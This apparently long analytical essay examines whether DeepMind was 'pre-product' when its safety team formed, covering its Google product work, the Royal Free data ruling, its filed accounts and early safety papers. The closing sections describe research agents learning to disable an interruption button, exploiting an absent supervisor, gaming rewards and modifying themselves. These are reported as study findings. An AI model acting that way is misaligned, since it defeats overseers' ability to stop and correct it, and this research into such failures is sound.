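The Android features, which DeepMind announced on 8 May 2018, ran on the phone itself. Adaptive Battery uses a neural network to predict which apps the owner will open in the next few hours, so that Android can limit the power used by the rest. Ben Poiesz, a Google product manager, told VentureBeat that early work with DeepMind had started shortly before Google released Oreo, the previous version of Android. At Google's developer conference, Dave Burke of Google claimed that apps woke the phone's processor 30 percent less often, according to Android Authority's *Google tackles battery life, brightness with Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness*. That figure measures background activity, and the gain in battery life could have been much smaller.

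Adaptive Brightness learns how the owner sets the brightness slider in different surroundings and then makes similar adjustments automatically. DeepMind reported that a "considerable proportion" of testers made fewer adjustments by hand, but it did not say how many. Murdoch and Wright (2018) explained to developers in *Getting screen brightness right for every user* that the feature was on by default in Android Pie, released that year.

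By 2018, DeepMind was helping to build products that had to learn people's preferences. These products support the commercial-demand explanation more than the cooling work does, because a recommender or brightness control that misjudges its users is a worse product. But the preferences were narrow. Adaptive Brightness has to learn the right level of light, and an owner who dislikes its choice can move the slider, which also gives the software a new example. Users could not ask either system in their own words to carry out a task. Neither of DeepMind's announcements mentions its technical safety team.

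### Maps, video and computing

DeepMind's other work for Google had targets that software could measure without asking people what they wanted. In Google Maps, the target was how long a trip actually took. On 3 September 2020, Lange and Perez announced in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* that DeepMind had helped improve the app's estimated arrival times.

Google's earlier models predicted the travel time for each short piece of road separately and added up the results. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, grouped about 20 connected pieces into a "supersegment" and trained a network that takes account of how they join. It predicts the time needed to cross each supersegment now and at several points over the next hour. If the first supersegment on a route will take ten minutes, the software uses the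 forecast for ten minutes from now to estimate the second, so it can allow for a rush hour that has not started yet.

Lange and Perez wrote that accuracy had improved "by up to 50%" in some cities. The figure refers to the reduction in trips whose estimates were wrong by more than some threshold. That reduction was 43 percent in Sydney and 51 percent in Taichung, but Google reported that more than 97 percent of its predictions were already accurate. If 3 percent of Sydney's estimates had been bad, a 43 percent cut would have raised accuracy only from 97 to 98.3 percent, though that is still a useful gain for an app with more than a billion users.

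The hardest part of putting the model into service was that training the same network twice could give noticeably different results. A researcher can throw away a bad run, but small differences in quality add up across millions of users. The team made training steadier with a technique from reinforcement learning that adjusts how quickly the network changes as it learns. This was reliability engineering, and the model did not need to infer travelers' intentions because they had already entered their destinations.

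The YouTube project used reinforcement learning more directly. MuZero is a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (11 February 2022) describes a version that chose how strongly to compress each frame of a video. On part of YouTube's live traffic, this version reduced the amount of data by 4 percent on average with no loss of quality.

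To judge compression, DeepMind combined several measures of quality and size into one score. MuZero earned a point only if it beat its own previous best score on the same video, according to Fortune (2022). Choosing such a score requires stating the right goal, which is also a central problem in alignment. It was manageable here because engineers already had accepted ways to measure picture quality. Anton Zhernov, who worked on the project, called the result "one tiny step into the real world". According to DeepMind, AlphaGo and its successors had until then concentrated on games. So DeepMind's best-known reinforcement learning systems were not yet running in Google's products when the safety team was publishing its early work on reinforcement learning, from 2016 to 2018.

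DeepMind developed AlphaEvolve after it began building chatbots. The system uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to write programs. Other software runs and scores the programs, and AlphaEvolve builds new attempts from the better ones. DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, published on 14 May 2025, reported that one of these programs had been helping to assign work to Google's computers for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. VentureBeat explained that much of this capacity had been stranded, for example on machines that had run out of memory while their processors still had room. AlphaEvolve also found a 23 percent faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1 percent.

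Google later offered AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, and in July 2026 made it generally available, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager. AlphaEvolve suits only problems for which software can check the answers. Its users must state their goal precisely enough to score, which removes much of the need to interpret what they mean. But the Gemini models inside it can respond to open-ended requests, unlike WaveNet or the model in Google Maps, so AlphaEvolve also depends on the work that made Gemini follow instructions.

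### Streams and the Royal Free

Streams, the hospital app that DeepMind agreed in 2015 to develop with the Royal Free, was the nearest thing DeepMind had to a product of its own, rather than work for Google. It first focused on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill patients if staff do not notice it in time. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, described how Streams checked test results automatically and sent an alert to the right clinician's phone, with information about the patient's earlier conditions. According to DeepMind, nurses said within a few weeks that it was saving them up to two hours a day. This is encouraging, but it is the supplier's report of what some users said, and it does not show whether patients did better.

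Accounts of whether Streams used machine learning conflict. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2017) called it "AI-powered". The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2017) disputed the many public statements denying any use of AI or machine learning, citing an official summary of research on predicting kidney injury with machine learning. Both the denials and the summary could be accurate, because an app can use a fixed rule to compare a blood test with a patient's earlier results while its developer plans research on better predictions. The summary is therefore good evidence of the research plan but weak evidence that machine learning produced the app's alerts.

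The dispute mattered because it involved about 1.6 million partial patient records, covered by an agreement that the Royal Free signed on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. Inside Privacy reported that the records included identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. A March 2017 academic article, quoted in a press column preserved by News Sniffer, found it striking that the parties presented the project as direct care for kidney injury yet needed data on all the trust's patients. The same column reported that Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had concluded that the arrangement had an "inappropriate legal basis".

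On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free, the hospital trust legally responsible for the records, had broken the law when it gave them to DeepMind. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in the test, and they would not reasonably have expected it. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. The regulator could impose fines of up to £500,000 but accepted a formal undertaking instead, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017).

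The trust had supplied the records for what HSF Kramer (2017) described as "clinical safety tests" of the app. Safety here meant checking that Streams worked properly for patients before staff relied on it. The app did not have to infer anyone's intentions or follow open-ended instructions, because its task was fixed and clinicians decided what to do about each alert. Better alignment would not have prevented the breach, since an app that never missed a case of kidney injury could still have used the same records unlawfully.

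In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and the team behind it would move to Google. By then, DeepMind had been developing or supplying the app for about three years for an outside organization, whose staff came to use it in their daily work. Whether that disproves the claim that DeepMind was pre-product depends on what counts as a product and whose product Streams was.

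## Whether a laboratory whose parent sells products can be called pre-product

Investors call a startup "pre-product" while it is still building the first thing it hopes to sell. The term is clear enough for most startups, because their first outside customer, first revenue, first system in daily use, and first complaints about how that system behaves all come close together. At DeepMind they came years apart, mainly because its owner was also its only paying customer.

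For DeepMind, "pre-product" can therefore mean any of four things:

- It had sold nothing to outsiders under its own name.
- It had no revenue.
- Nothing it had built was in working use.
- It had no product whose value depended on alignment methods.

Alignment methods are techniques for making a system pursue a goal that its designers cannot reduce to a simple measurement. One is training the system on people's judgments of its behavior. A chatbot's value depends on such methods because no instrument measures whether an answer was helpful, but a cooling controller does not need them to be valuable because its owner can see the savings on the electricity bill.

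DeepMind had no revenue in 2015, but in 2018 its software was running in several Google products. The most important year is 2016, because the public first learned of the safety team that November.

### Streams and outside customers

DeepMind had no revenue in 2015, but that year it started working for an outside customer, the Royal Free hospital trust. According to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, clinicians from the trust approached the company in July, when it had no experience of providing healthcare services. The transfer of patient data began in November.

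In 2016 DeepMind behaved increasingly like a supplier. In April it bought a small British company, Hark Health Solutions, for £1.4 million. Its app Streams was still in clinical testing for much of the year. In November DeepMind and the Royal Free trust signed a five-year agreement, and Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* reported that the app was by then registered with Britain's medical devices regulator. A second London trust, Imperial, followed in December, according to Digital Health's *Google Deepmind and Imperial in streams deal* (2016). DeepMind eventually had agreements with six trusts, according to PYMNTS's *UK Hospitals Sign Patient Data Deals With Google*.

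DeepMind did not yet charge for its health work. In June 2018 DeepMind (2018) wrote that it was still developing a longer-term business model for this work. MobiHealthNews' *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* quoted more of the statement, in which DeepMind said that it wanted to prove first that its technology improved care and reduced costs, and that it was considering prices that depended partly on the benefits. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported that the company's own panel of outside reviewers urged it to explain how it intended to make money. The reviewers did not believe that DeepMind had a hidden agenda, but they thought the public would suspect one without an explanation.

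It is a weak defense of "pre-product" to say that DeepMind had taken no payment from outsiders by the end of 2018, though the term was literally true in all three years if a product must be sold for money. A company that gives away a new service in the hope of charging later already has a product. A hospital that used Streams every day had a supplier and a contract, whatever it paid. Google Search is also a product, though its users don't pay for it.

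If Streams counts as a product, whether the safety team came first depends on when the product began. The first agreement with the Royal Free, in September 2015, preceded the safety team's public appearance by more than a year, but regular use in the hospital, after testing, began at about the same time as that appearance or later. In either case, Streams is a poor test of the commercial-demand explanation. The app's task was fixed and DeepMind said it would not use machine learning, so its customers gave the company no reason to hire an alignment researcher.

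### Revenue in the filed accounts

In accounts filed with Companies House, the UK's public company registry, DeepMind reported that its revenue rose from zero in 2015 to £40 million in 2016. All of it was "technical service fees" from other companies in the Alphabet group. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* also noted that none of the money came from external clients.

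The table compares turnover with administrative expenses, which cover staff, computing and most of DeepMind's other costs. The 2017 expenses come from Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018), and the 2020 expenses from TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). The other figures come from DeepMind's filings.

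| Year | Turnover (£m) | Administrative expenses (£m) | Turnover as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 54 | 0% |
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | 24% |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | 16% |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | 18% |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 37% |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 106% |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 109% |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 107% |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 110% |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 119% |

DeepMind had no revenue in 2015 and some in 2016, when Google began paying it fees, but its work for Google may have started earlier. Suleyman said in June 2015 that DeepMind's tool was already running in Google's production systems. If he was right, Google used the company's software for at least half a year without paying a separate fee for it.

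The early fees seem to have paid for applied work. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Business Insider that the 2017 turnover of £54 million mostly reflected work for Google, such as cooling its data centers and improving Google Assistant. Business Insider added that the figure did not yet include money from healthcare. Given the spokeswoman's statement, the turnover is fair evidence that DeepMind supplied services of some commercial value. It is weaker evidence of how much those services were worth, because the buyer and seller had the same owner.

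According to Quartz, DeepMind's costs in 2016 included a "management service fee" of £41.1 million for things like property and computer systems, slightly more than its turnover. If DeepMind paid that fee to Google, as the name suggests, it nearly canceled out what Google paid DeepMind.

In 2016 the fees for its services covered about a quarter of DeepMind's expenses, and in the next two years less than a fifth. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018. Google appears to have covered much of the gap with loans. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported that one of Google's Irish companies waived a £1.1 billion loan and the interest on it in 2019. So most of what Google spent on DeepMind during the safety team's early years was not payment for services.

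### The new wording of 2019

In its accounts for 2019, DeepMind stopped describing its turnover as "technical service fees" and called it "research and development remuneration". It also reported there that it had transferred intellectual property to another group company on 31 October 2019, as part of a wider reorganization.

The transfer may have been the reason for the new wording, but DeepMind did not say so, and this is a guess from the dates and amounts. A company that owns its technology can charge others for services based on it, but if another company owns the technology, it makes more sense for that owner to pay for the research. Two months of DeepMind's expenses in 2019 came to about £120 million, so if the owner began to cover all its costs in November, that would explain much of the £163 million rise in turnover.

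From 2020 onward, turnover exceeded expenses every year, by between 6 and 19 percent. This looks like a cost-plus arrangement, in which the customer covers the supplier's costs and adds a margin. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that the company includes a margin in its service fees and bases its revenue on financial results agreed by the parties.

OpenAI's British subsidiary works in the same way. Its income in 2025 came from its American parent, which reimbursed it for research and other services and added a margin, and not from British ChatGPT subscribers. According to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), the subsidiary reported turnover of £293 million and a profit of £20.3 million that year, while the whole OpenAI group had an operating loss of about $8 billion, excluding non-cash items.

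When a parent company pays its laboratory's costs plus a margin, the laboratory's turnover measures its spending. At a margin of 8 percent, a safety researcher hired for £100,000 a year adds £108,000 to turnover, even if she works only on hypothetical machines and no product ever uses her results. That £108,000 is therefore not a sign of commercial demand for her work.

When DeepMind announced its first profit, for 2020, an anonymous source made a harsher criticism to CNBC. Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that the source doubted DeepMind had many revenue streams and said Alphabet's payments for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary". TechTalks raised the possibility of "creative accounting", and DeepMind did not comment on it.

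"Entirely" is probably too strong. Tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what independent companies would, and DeepMind's auditors wrote in 2025 that they had reviewed its policy on such prices. But the source was right that the profit was not a sign of sudden success with customers. DeepMind's turnover tripled in 2020 while its expenses rose by only 9 percent, which a new pricing arrangement explains better than a surge in the use of its systems.

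The later accounts are an even poorer guide to products. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) states that the merger had no impact on the company's operations. In 2024, when Google was selling access to the Gemini models that the merged group had built, DeepMind's turnover fell by £202 million because its expenses had fallen. The legal entity that files these accounts also differs from the laboratory in the ordinary sense, because other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce.

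DeepMind's accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, and the press does not seem to have reported on them by early October. Another year of payments from Alphabet would not change whether DeepMind could be called pre-product in 2016.

So the small fees of 2016 to 2018 are better evidence of products than the billions that came later. They also show why revenue is a bad test of whether a laboratory is pre-product. A startup can spend years preparing a chatbot before it earns anything, and it will want the chatbot to follow instructions during all that time. A laboratory can also receive hundreds of millions of pounds from its owner without having anything to sell.

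### Working use and the need for alignment

If "pre-product" means having nothing in working use, DeepMind was no longer pre-product by 2016 and probably by 2015, though the only evidence for 2015 is Suleyman's remark. In 2016 operators at Google's data centers were following advice from DeepMind's cooling software. By the end of 2018 DeepMind's software controlled some of that cooling automatically, and its other systems produced Google Assistant's voices, recommended apps and managed phone batteries.

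None of these systems clearly depended on alignment methods. The cooling team could measure energy use, WaveNet read out answers that other software had chosen, and Streams performed a fixed task. Google Play's recommendations are the most doubtful case because the model had to learn people's preferences, although engineers could score it by installation rates.

Someone could reasonably count the Google Play recommender as a product that needed alignment, since guessing what users want is part of alignment. The first such product would then date from about 2018, still after the safety team was formed.

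| Meaning of "pre-product" | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sold to outsiders | True | True if only paid sales count | True if only paid sales count |
| No revenue | True | False | False |
| Nothing in working use | Probably false | False | False |
| No product that needs alignment methods | True, as far as anyone knows | True, as far as anyone knows | True, unless recommendations count |

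### The argument in two premises

The claim about DeepMind matters because people use it to argue against the commercial-demand explanation. Written out, the argument is short:

1. DeepMind had a safety team before it had products.
2. A company has commercial demand for alignment only once it has products.
3. Therefore commercial demand did not create DeepMind's safety team.

The argument has two premises about dates. The first is that the safety team began before the company's first product, and the second is that the company had no commercial need for alignment before that product. If both are true, the team began before the need arose, so the need cannot be why the team was created.

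This argument works only if *P* is the same date in both premises. People who call DeepMind pre-product can point out that it sold nothing to the public and lost money for years. On that reading, *P* is the date of its first sale or its first profit. But the second premise is not plausible for either date, because an owner can need well-behaved AI for its own services long before its laboratory makes a sale.

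Suppose an owner asks its laboratory in 2012 for an assistant that follows instructions. The laboratory sets up a safety team in 2013 to build it, and makes its first sale to an outsider in 2017. The team came four years before the first sale, but it exists entirely because of commercial demand. Here *T* < *P* is true and *P* ≤ *D* is false, so the conclusion does not follow.

Revenue is a similarly poor test of whether a laboratory is pre-product, because a company can have a commercial need for alignment while it is still developing a product that has earned nothing. By this test, safety came first at DeepMind, since a part-time safety researcher joined in about 2013 and the company's first fees date from 2016.

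Both premises are doubtful if "product" means a system in working use. Whether the team came before DeepMind's first working system depends on whether one part-time researcher counts as a team. And a company about to release its first chatbot needs alignment even though it has nothing in use.

The argument is strongest if "product" means one whose value depends on alignment methods. DeepMind's safety team existed by late November 2016, and no known DeepMind product before then needed such methods. This definition also makes the second premise much more plausible, because users cannot complain that a product they do not have is misaligned.

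The argument still does not rule out that DeepMind created its safety team with future products in mind. A company can hire people for products it expects to build, as car makers hire safety engineers before a new model goes on sale, and DeepMind's founders hoped to build AGI. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that demand from DeepMind's existing products did not create its safety team.

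### Google's needs and DeepMind's work

Google's ownership also makes it hard to treat DeepMind as a company with no product that needed alignment. Google had an enormous number of users when it bought the laboratory, and many of its services had to infer what people wanted from very little information, such as a search query of two or three words. An owner with such problems can ask its laboratory for help directly or give more money to researchers whose work looks useful, so the laboratory can be under pressure to work on them even if it has no product of its own.

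DeepMind was exposed to commercial pressure from its parent because it had no other source of income on a similar scale. TechTalks argued in 2021 that growing dependence on Google's purchases could push the laboratory toward research that would quickly turn a profit. Julian Huppert, who chaired the outside panel reviewing DeepMind's health work, saw a risk that Alphabet would press the laboratory to exploit its access to data for monopolistic profits, according to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*.

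DeepMind also took credit for Google's reach. In 2021 a spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "powering products and infrastructure that enrich the lives of billions", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The spokesperson was describing collaborations that had gone on for years, which a reader would not expect of a pre-product laboratory.

These points justify calling the phrase misleading, but they are weaker evidence about the safety team because they concern what an owner could do. Neither TechTalks nor Huppert identified a case where Google asked DeepMind's safety researchers to solve a problem for a product. Google also did not own DeepMind in 2013, when Legg says the first safety researcher joined.

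The defense of the claim rests on what Google is known to have asked for. Before 2019 it wanted lower energy use, natural speech, better app recommendations and longer battery life, and engineers could measure progress on each at least roughly. Any needs Google passed down to DeepMind's researchers in this period would have been these, and none of them called for a group that studied how an advanced AI might resist interruption.

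People who knew DeepMind also described it as distant from products. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), a former employee who had worked with the ethics team recalled an early premise that staff would do only research and that "it wouldn't be about making money". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. Until 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact.

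These memories and labels fit most of the laboratory better than the applied group, which TechTalks described as a separate division. A researcher elsewhere in DeepMind could spend years without working on anything that Google used, while the applied group worked on little else. The former employee's description of the early premise could therefore be accurate even though Google was paying fees by 2016.

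DeepMind's accounts also support the defense. In 2016 its expenses exceeded its fees by £124 million. Google was not buying finished services with that money, though it may have expected it to produce valuable products one day. If Google had wanted only cheaper cooling and a better voice for the Assistant, it would have had little reason to fund the rest of the laboratory.

The defense's one weak point is the word "known". Suleyman did not name the production systems he had in mind in 2015, and Google is not obliged to publish its internal requests. One of those requests may have involved a goal that was hard to write down. But it could help explain why the team existed only if it had reached the safety researchers or the people who hired them.

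On balance, the critics are right that "pre-product" gives the wrong picture of DeepMind, which was supplying a business with an enormous number of users when the public learned of its safety researchers. But the defenders are probably right about how the team began, because the products DeepMind is known to have worked on gave Google no obvious reason to want those researchers.

### Two imaginary laboratories

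Two thought experiments help to separate the influence of an owner from the influence of a product.

Suppose first that a pension fund had bought DeepMind in January 2014, with the same founders and staff. The fund has no data centers, voice assistant or app store. It wants the laboratory to be worth more in twenty years and otherwise leaves it alone.

If DeepMind had belonged to a pension fund instead of Google, its applied work would have been very different. The fund would have had no engineer to email Suleyman about cooling servers, as Google did. DeepMind would have had to find outside customers to use its methods, and it might have begun charging them sooner than it did. In fact, it lacked paying outside customers partly because it belonged to Google, which used its software and supplied its money, so that lack is poor evidence that the laboratory was far from commerce.

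The safety work would probably have changed less, at least at first, because Legg would have had the same worries. If the team had then grown as it did under Google, Google's products would not be needed to explain its growth. If the fund had refused to pay for more researchers, that would show that the team depended on a generous owner, but not that it depended on an owner with products. The commercial-demand explanation would gain support only if the team had stayed small because no service needed its results.

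A pension fund that owned DeepMind would also have had a financial reason to care about alignment, since it would want any AGI the company built to be under control and worth owning. Imagining such an owner therefore removes Google's products but not the hope of future profit. DeepMind was in a similar position before 2014, when it belonged to its founders and private investors, and it apparently hired its first safety researcher in that period. This is some evidence that DeepMind did not need a parent with products to begin safety work, though it concerns a single part-time job.

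A different laboratory might sell an automatic controller to a hundred factories and have a safety team that never sees it. The safety team and the controller group would work separately, share no data and never discuss each other's problems. Nobody could call this laboratory pre-product in any ordinary sense, since it would have customers, revenue and a system in daily use, yet the controller would have no effect on what the safety team studies.

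The case is different if the two groups are connected. If the factories' payments cover the safety team's salaries, the controller helps fund the team but does not determine which problems it studies. If the controller's engineers ask the team for help with an off switch that the software has learned to avoid, a product has shaped the research. If a safety researcher only reads about the controller and uses it to illustrate a paper she had already planned, the influence is small.

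DeepMind's financial connection was weak in the early years, because service fees covered only a quarter of expenses in 2016 and less in the next two years. The other connections depend on who talked to whom and which problems the researchers took up as a result. Product dates don't show this, because a laboratory may leave its safety team alone even if it has many products, or direct the team's work toward something it only plans to sell.

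### A more accurate description

A better version of the claim is that DeepMind had a safety team before it had any known product that needed alignment methods. This is true whether the team began with the part-time researcher of about 2013 or with the group the press discovered in November 2016. Only this meaning of "product" makes the argument about commercial demand reasonably strong.

A description of the whole company should mention that Google was already using its software when the safety team became publicly known. Otherwise, a reader could still think the laboratory did no commercial work. The shorter statement "DeepMind had a safety team before it built chatbots" is also true, but it doesn't explain why chatbots matter to the argument.

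The claim should keep the word "known", because it would be in doubt if someone found that DeepMind had deployed a system before November 2016 that had to learn a goal its engineers could not measure. The production systems that Suleyman mentioned in June 2015 would be the first to check.

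## What the safety team studied from 2016 to 2018 and where its problems came from

From 2016 to 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers and their collaborators published papers on off switches, on software that learns its goals from human judgments, and on small simulated worlds in which agents misbehave. Google was using DeepMind's software throughout those years, so the engineers who built it could have given the team some of these problems. The papers and their authors' earlier work are the best evidence of whether they did.

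### How applied work could shape an agenda

DeepMind's applied work could affect which problems the safety team studied, in what order and with what methods. Engineers could pass on a problem they had met in a working service. They could also provide a method or a place to test one, such as a simulator built from a data center's records. The safety team could also gain people and money from applied work, if engineers moved to the team or Google's fees paid its salaries.

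These kinds of influence would leave different evidence. Researchers who take a problem from a working service have good reason to mention the service as motivation. A test setting is easier to recognize, because papers have to describe their experiments. If people moved between the groups, their names should appear in the author lists or acknowledgments of both groups' papers. The researchers' own accounts could also be evidence of any of these influences, though people forget, and they may prefer to think that they chose their own problems.

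Publication dates are the hardest evidence to dispute, since a problem published in 2011 cannot have come from a service that began in 2016. Stated motivations are less trustworthy, because researchers write introductions partly to persuade reviewers that a problem is general, and they may leave out whatever first made them think of it. Knowing who paid a researcher is the least informative, because it does not explain why they picked one problem over another.

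### Agents that do not resist interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* begins with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, because the outdoor job is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor trips are therefore worth about 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from reward will come to prefer sorting. The designers chose the right reward, but the shutdowns changed what the robot learned from it. Another robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

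Their solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, instead of an event in its surroundings. Let *π*(*a*) be the probability that the agent would choose action *a* by itself, and *ρ*(*a*) the probability of that action under the behavior the operator wants to impose, such as stopping. When someone presses the button, the agent takes action *a* with probability

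θ*ρ*(*a*) + (1 − θ)*π*(*a*),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.9, the imposed behavior takes over after nine presses in ten, on average. Orseau and Armstrong kept θ below 1 because an agent that people always stopped at the same place might never learn what lay beyond it, and they let θ rise toward 1 over time. This makes sense in a theory of what an agent learns in the long run. In a chiller plant it would be unacceptable, and DeepMind's cooling engineers promised operators an override that worked every time.

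Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its choices become as good as those of an ideal agent that expects no more interruptions. They then compared two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

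- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*ₙ)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses *a*ₙ, the action the agent actually takes there. Suppose *r* is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces the robot to stop, an action worth 2. Q-learning's target is 9, the same as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa's target is 1.8, so a robot that uses Sarsa learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by making it use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

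Those proofs assume a limited number of situations, each reachable from every other. To go further, Orseau and Armstrong turned to the work of Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, and no real computer could run it. AIXI lacked the long-run guarantee they needed, so they adapted a related agent by Hutter and Tor Lattimore and proved that their version was safely interruptible. Nobody can build that agent either, so the proof would not have helped anyone run a product. Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had worried that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down, and Orseau and Armstrong offered their result as a counterexample.

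The problem of safely interrupting an agent also came from outside DeepMind. In 2015, Armstrong had proposed that designers could give an agent "compensatory rewards" to cancel the effect of an interruption. "Corrigibility", a paper he wrote that year with Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a third co-author, covered related ideas. Soares and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) classed the problem as one part of corrigibility, which means building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Armstrong was also a MIRI research associate, according to the institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

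His 2015 proposal came before DeepMind joined the cooling project in 2016, so the problem can't have come from that project. The production systems that Suleyman mentioned in June 2015 are harder to rule out by date, but nothing in the paper suggests that the problem came from them.

### Learning a goal from human preferences

The following year, the team worked with OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, on tasks whose rewards are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A person can recognize a well-scrambled egg without being able to define one in terms of the robot's sensors.

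Their method shows a person two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain the answers. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. The model takes the probability that the person prefers the first clip to be

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

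If the two clips have equal totals of predicted reward, the probability that the person prefers the first is 50 percent, and if the first clip's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random. The agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it could, and its new behavior supplied more clips to compare.

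With 700 human comparisons per task, this approach nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the agent never received the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a standard algorithm that received the real score, because people gave it credit for progress toward overtaking other cars. The team's most persuasive result was teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

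One experiment also produced a clear case of misalignment. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated them, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

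"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites Bostrom and other writers on the gap between human values and the goals of AI systems as a motive for the research. It also describes the work as a step toward "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks". For an Atari game, it estimates costs of about $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage. None of this ties the research to a service that Google was running. The tests used public games and simulated robots, and the technique built on academic work from before 2015.

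Leike had also worked on a similar problem before he joined DeepMind. In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that it had hired him and described his joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind on what an agent should do when its reward becomes sparse or disappears because nobody is supervising it. One answer is for the agent to learn from occasional human comparisons, so the 2017 paper probably grew out of that collaboration.

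DeepMind's recommender for Google Play also learned from pairs, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection. Christiano and colleagues took their formula from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn comparisons into scores, so two groups could easily have started using comparisons independently. The method later became important for chatbots, but that doesn't show what its inventors intended.

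### Eight problems in small worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of tests for problems that other researchers had mostly described in words. Each test is a gridworld, a board of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In several of them, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step.

Each world has a reward, which the agent sees and learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. If the two differ, Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something important. If they are the same, it is a robustness problem, because the goal is right but something makes it hard to achieve safely. The team trained two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world that suited them.

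| Problem | The world | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A tile on the path stops the agent half the time, and a button disables it | A2C used the button, Rainbow ignored the interruptions |
| Side effects | A box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it where the agent cannot move it back | Both ignored whether they could move it back |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
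| Reward gaming | A boat should circle a track, and a gardener should water tomatoes | Both moved back and forth for points, and both used a bucket that made every tomato look watered |
| Self-modification | A drink gives a small reward but makes later moves mostly random | Rainbow drank it (the test did not suit A2C) |
| Distributional shift | A lake of lava changes shape after training | Both did badly, with average scores of −72.5 (Rainbow) and −78.5 (A2C) |
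| Adversaries | A friend, a foe or chance decides which box holds the reward | A2C did nearly as well as possible, Rainbow struggled against the foe |
| Safe exploration | A robot must cross an island without touching the water | Both learned the route, but only after entering the water more than 100 times |

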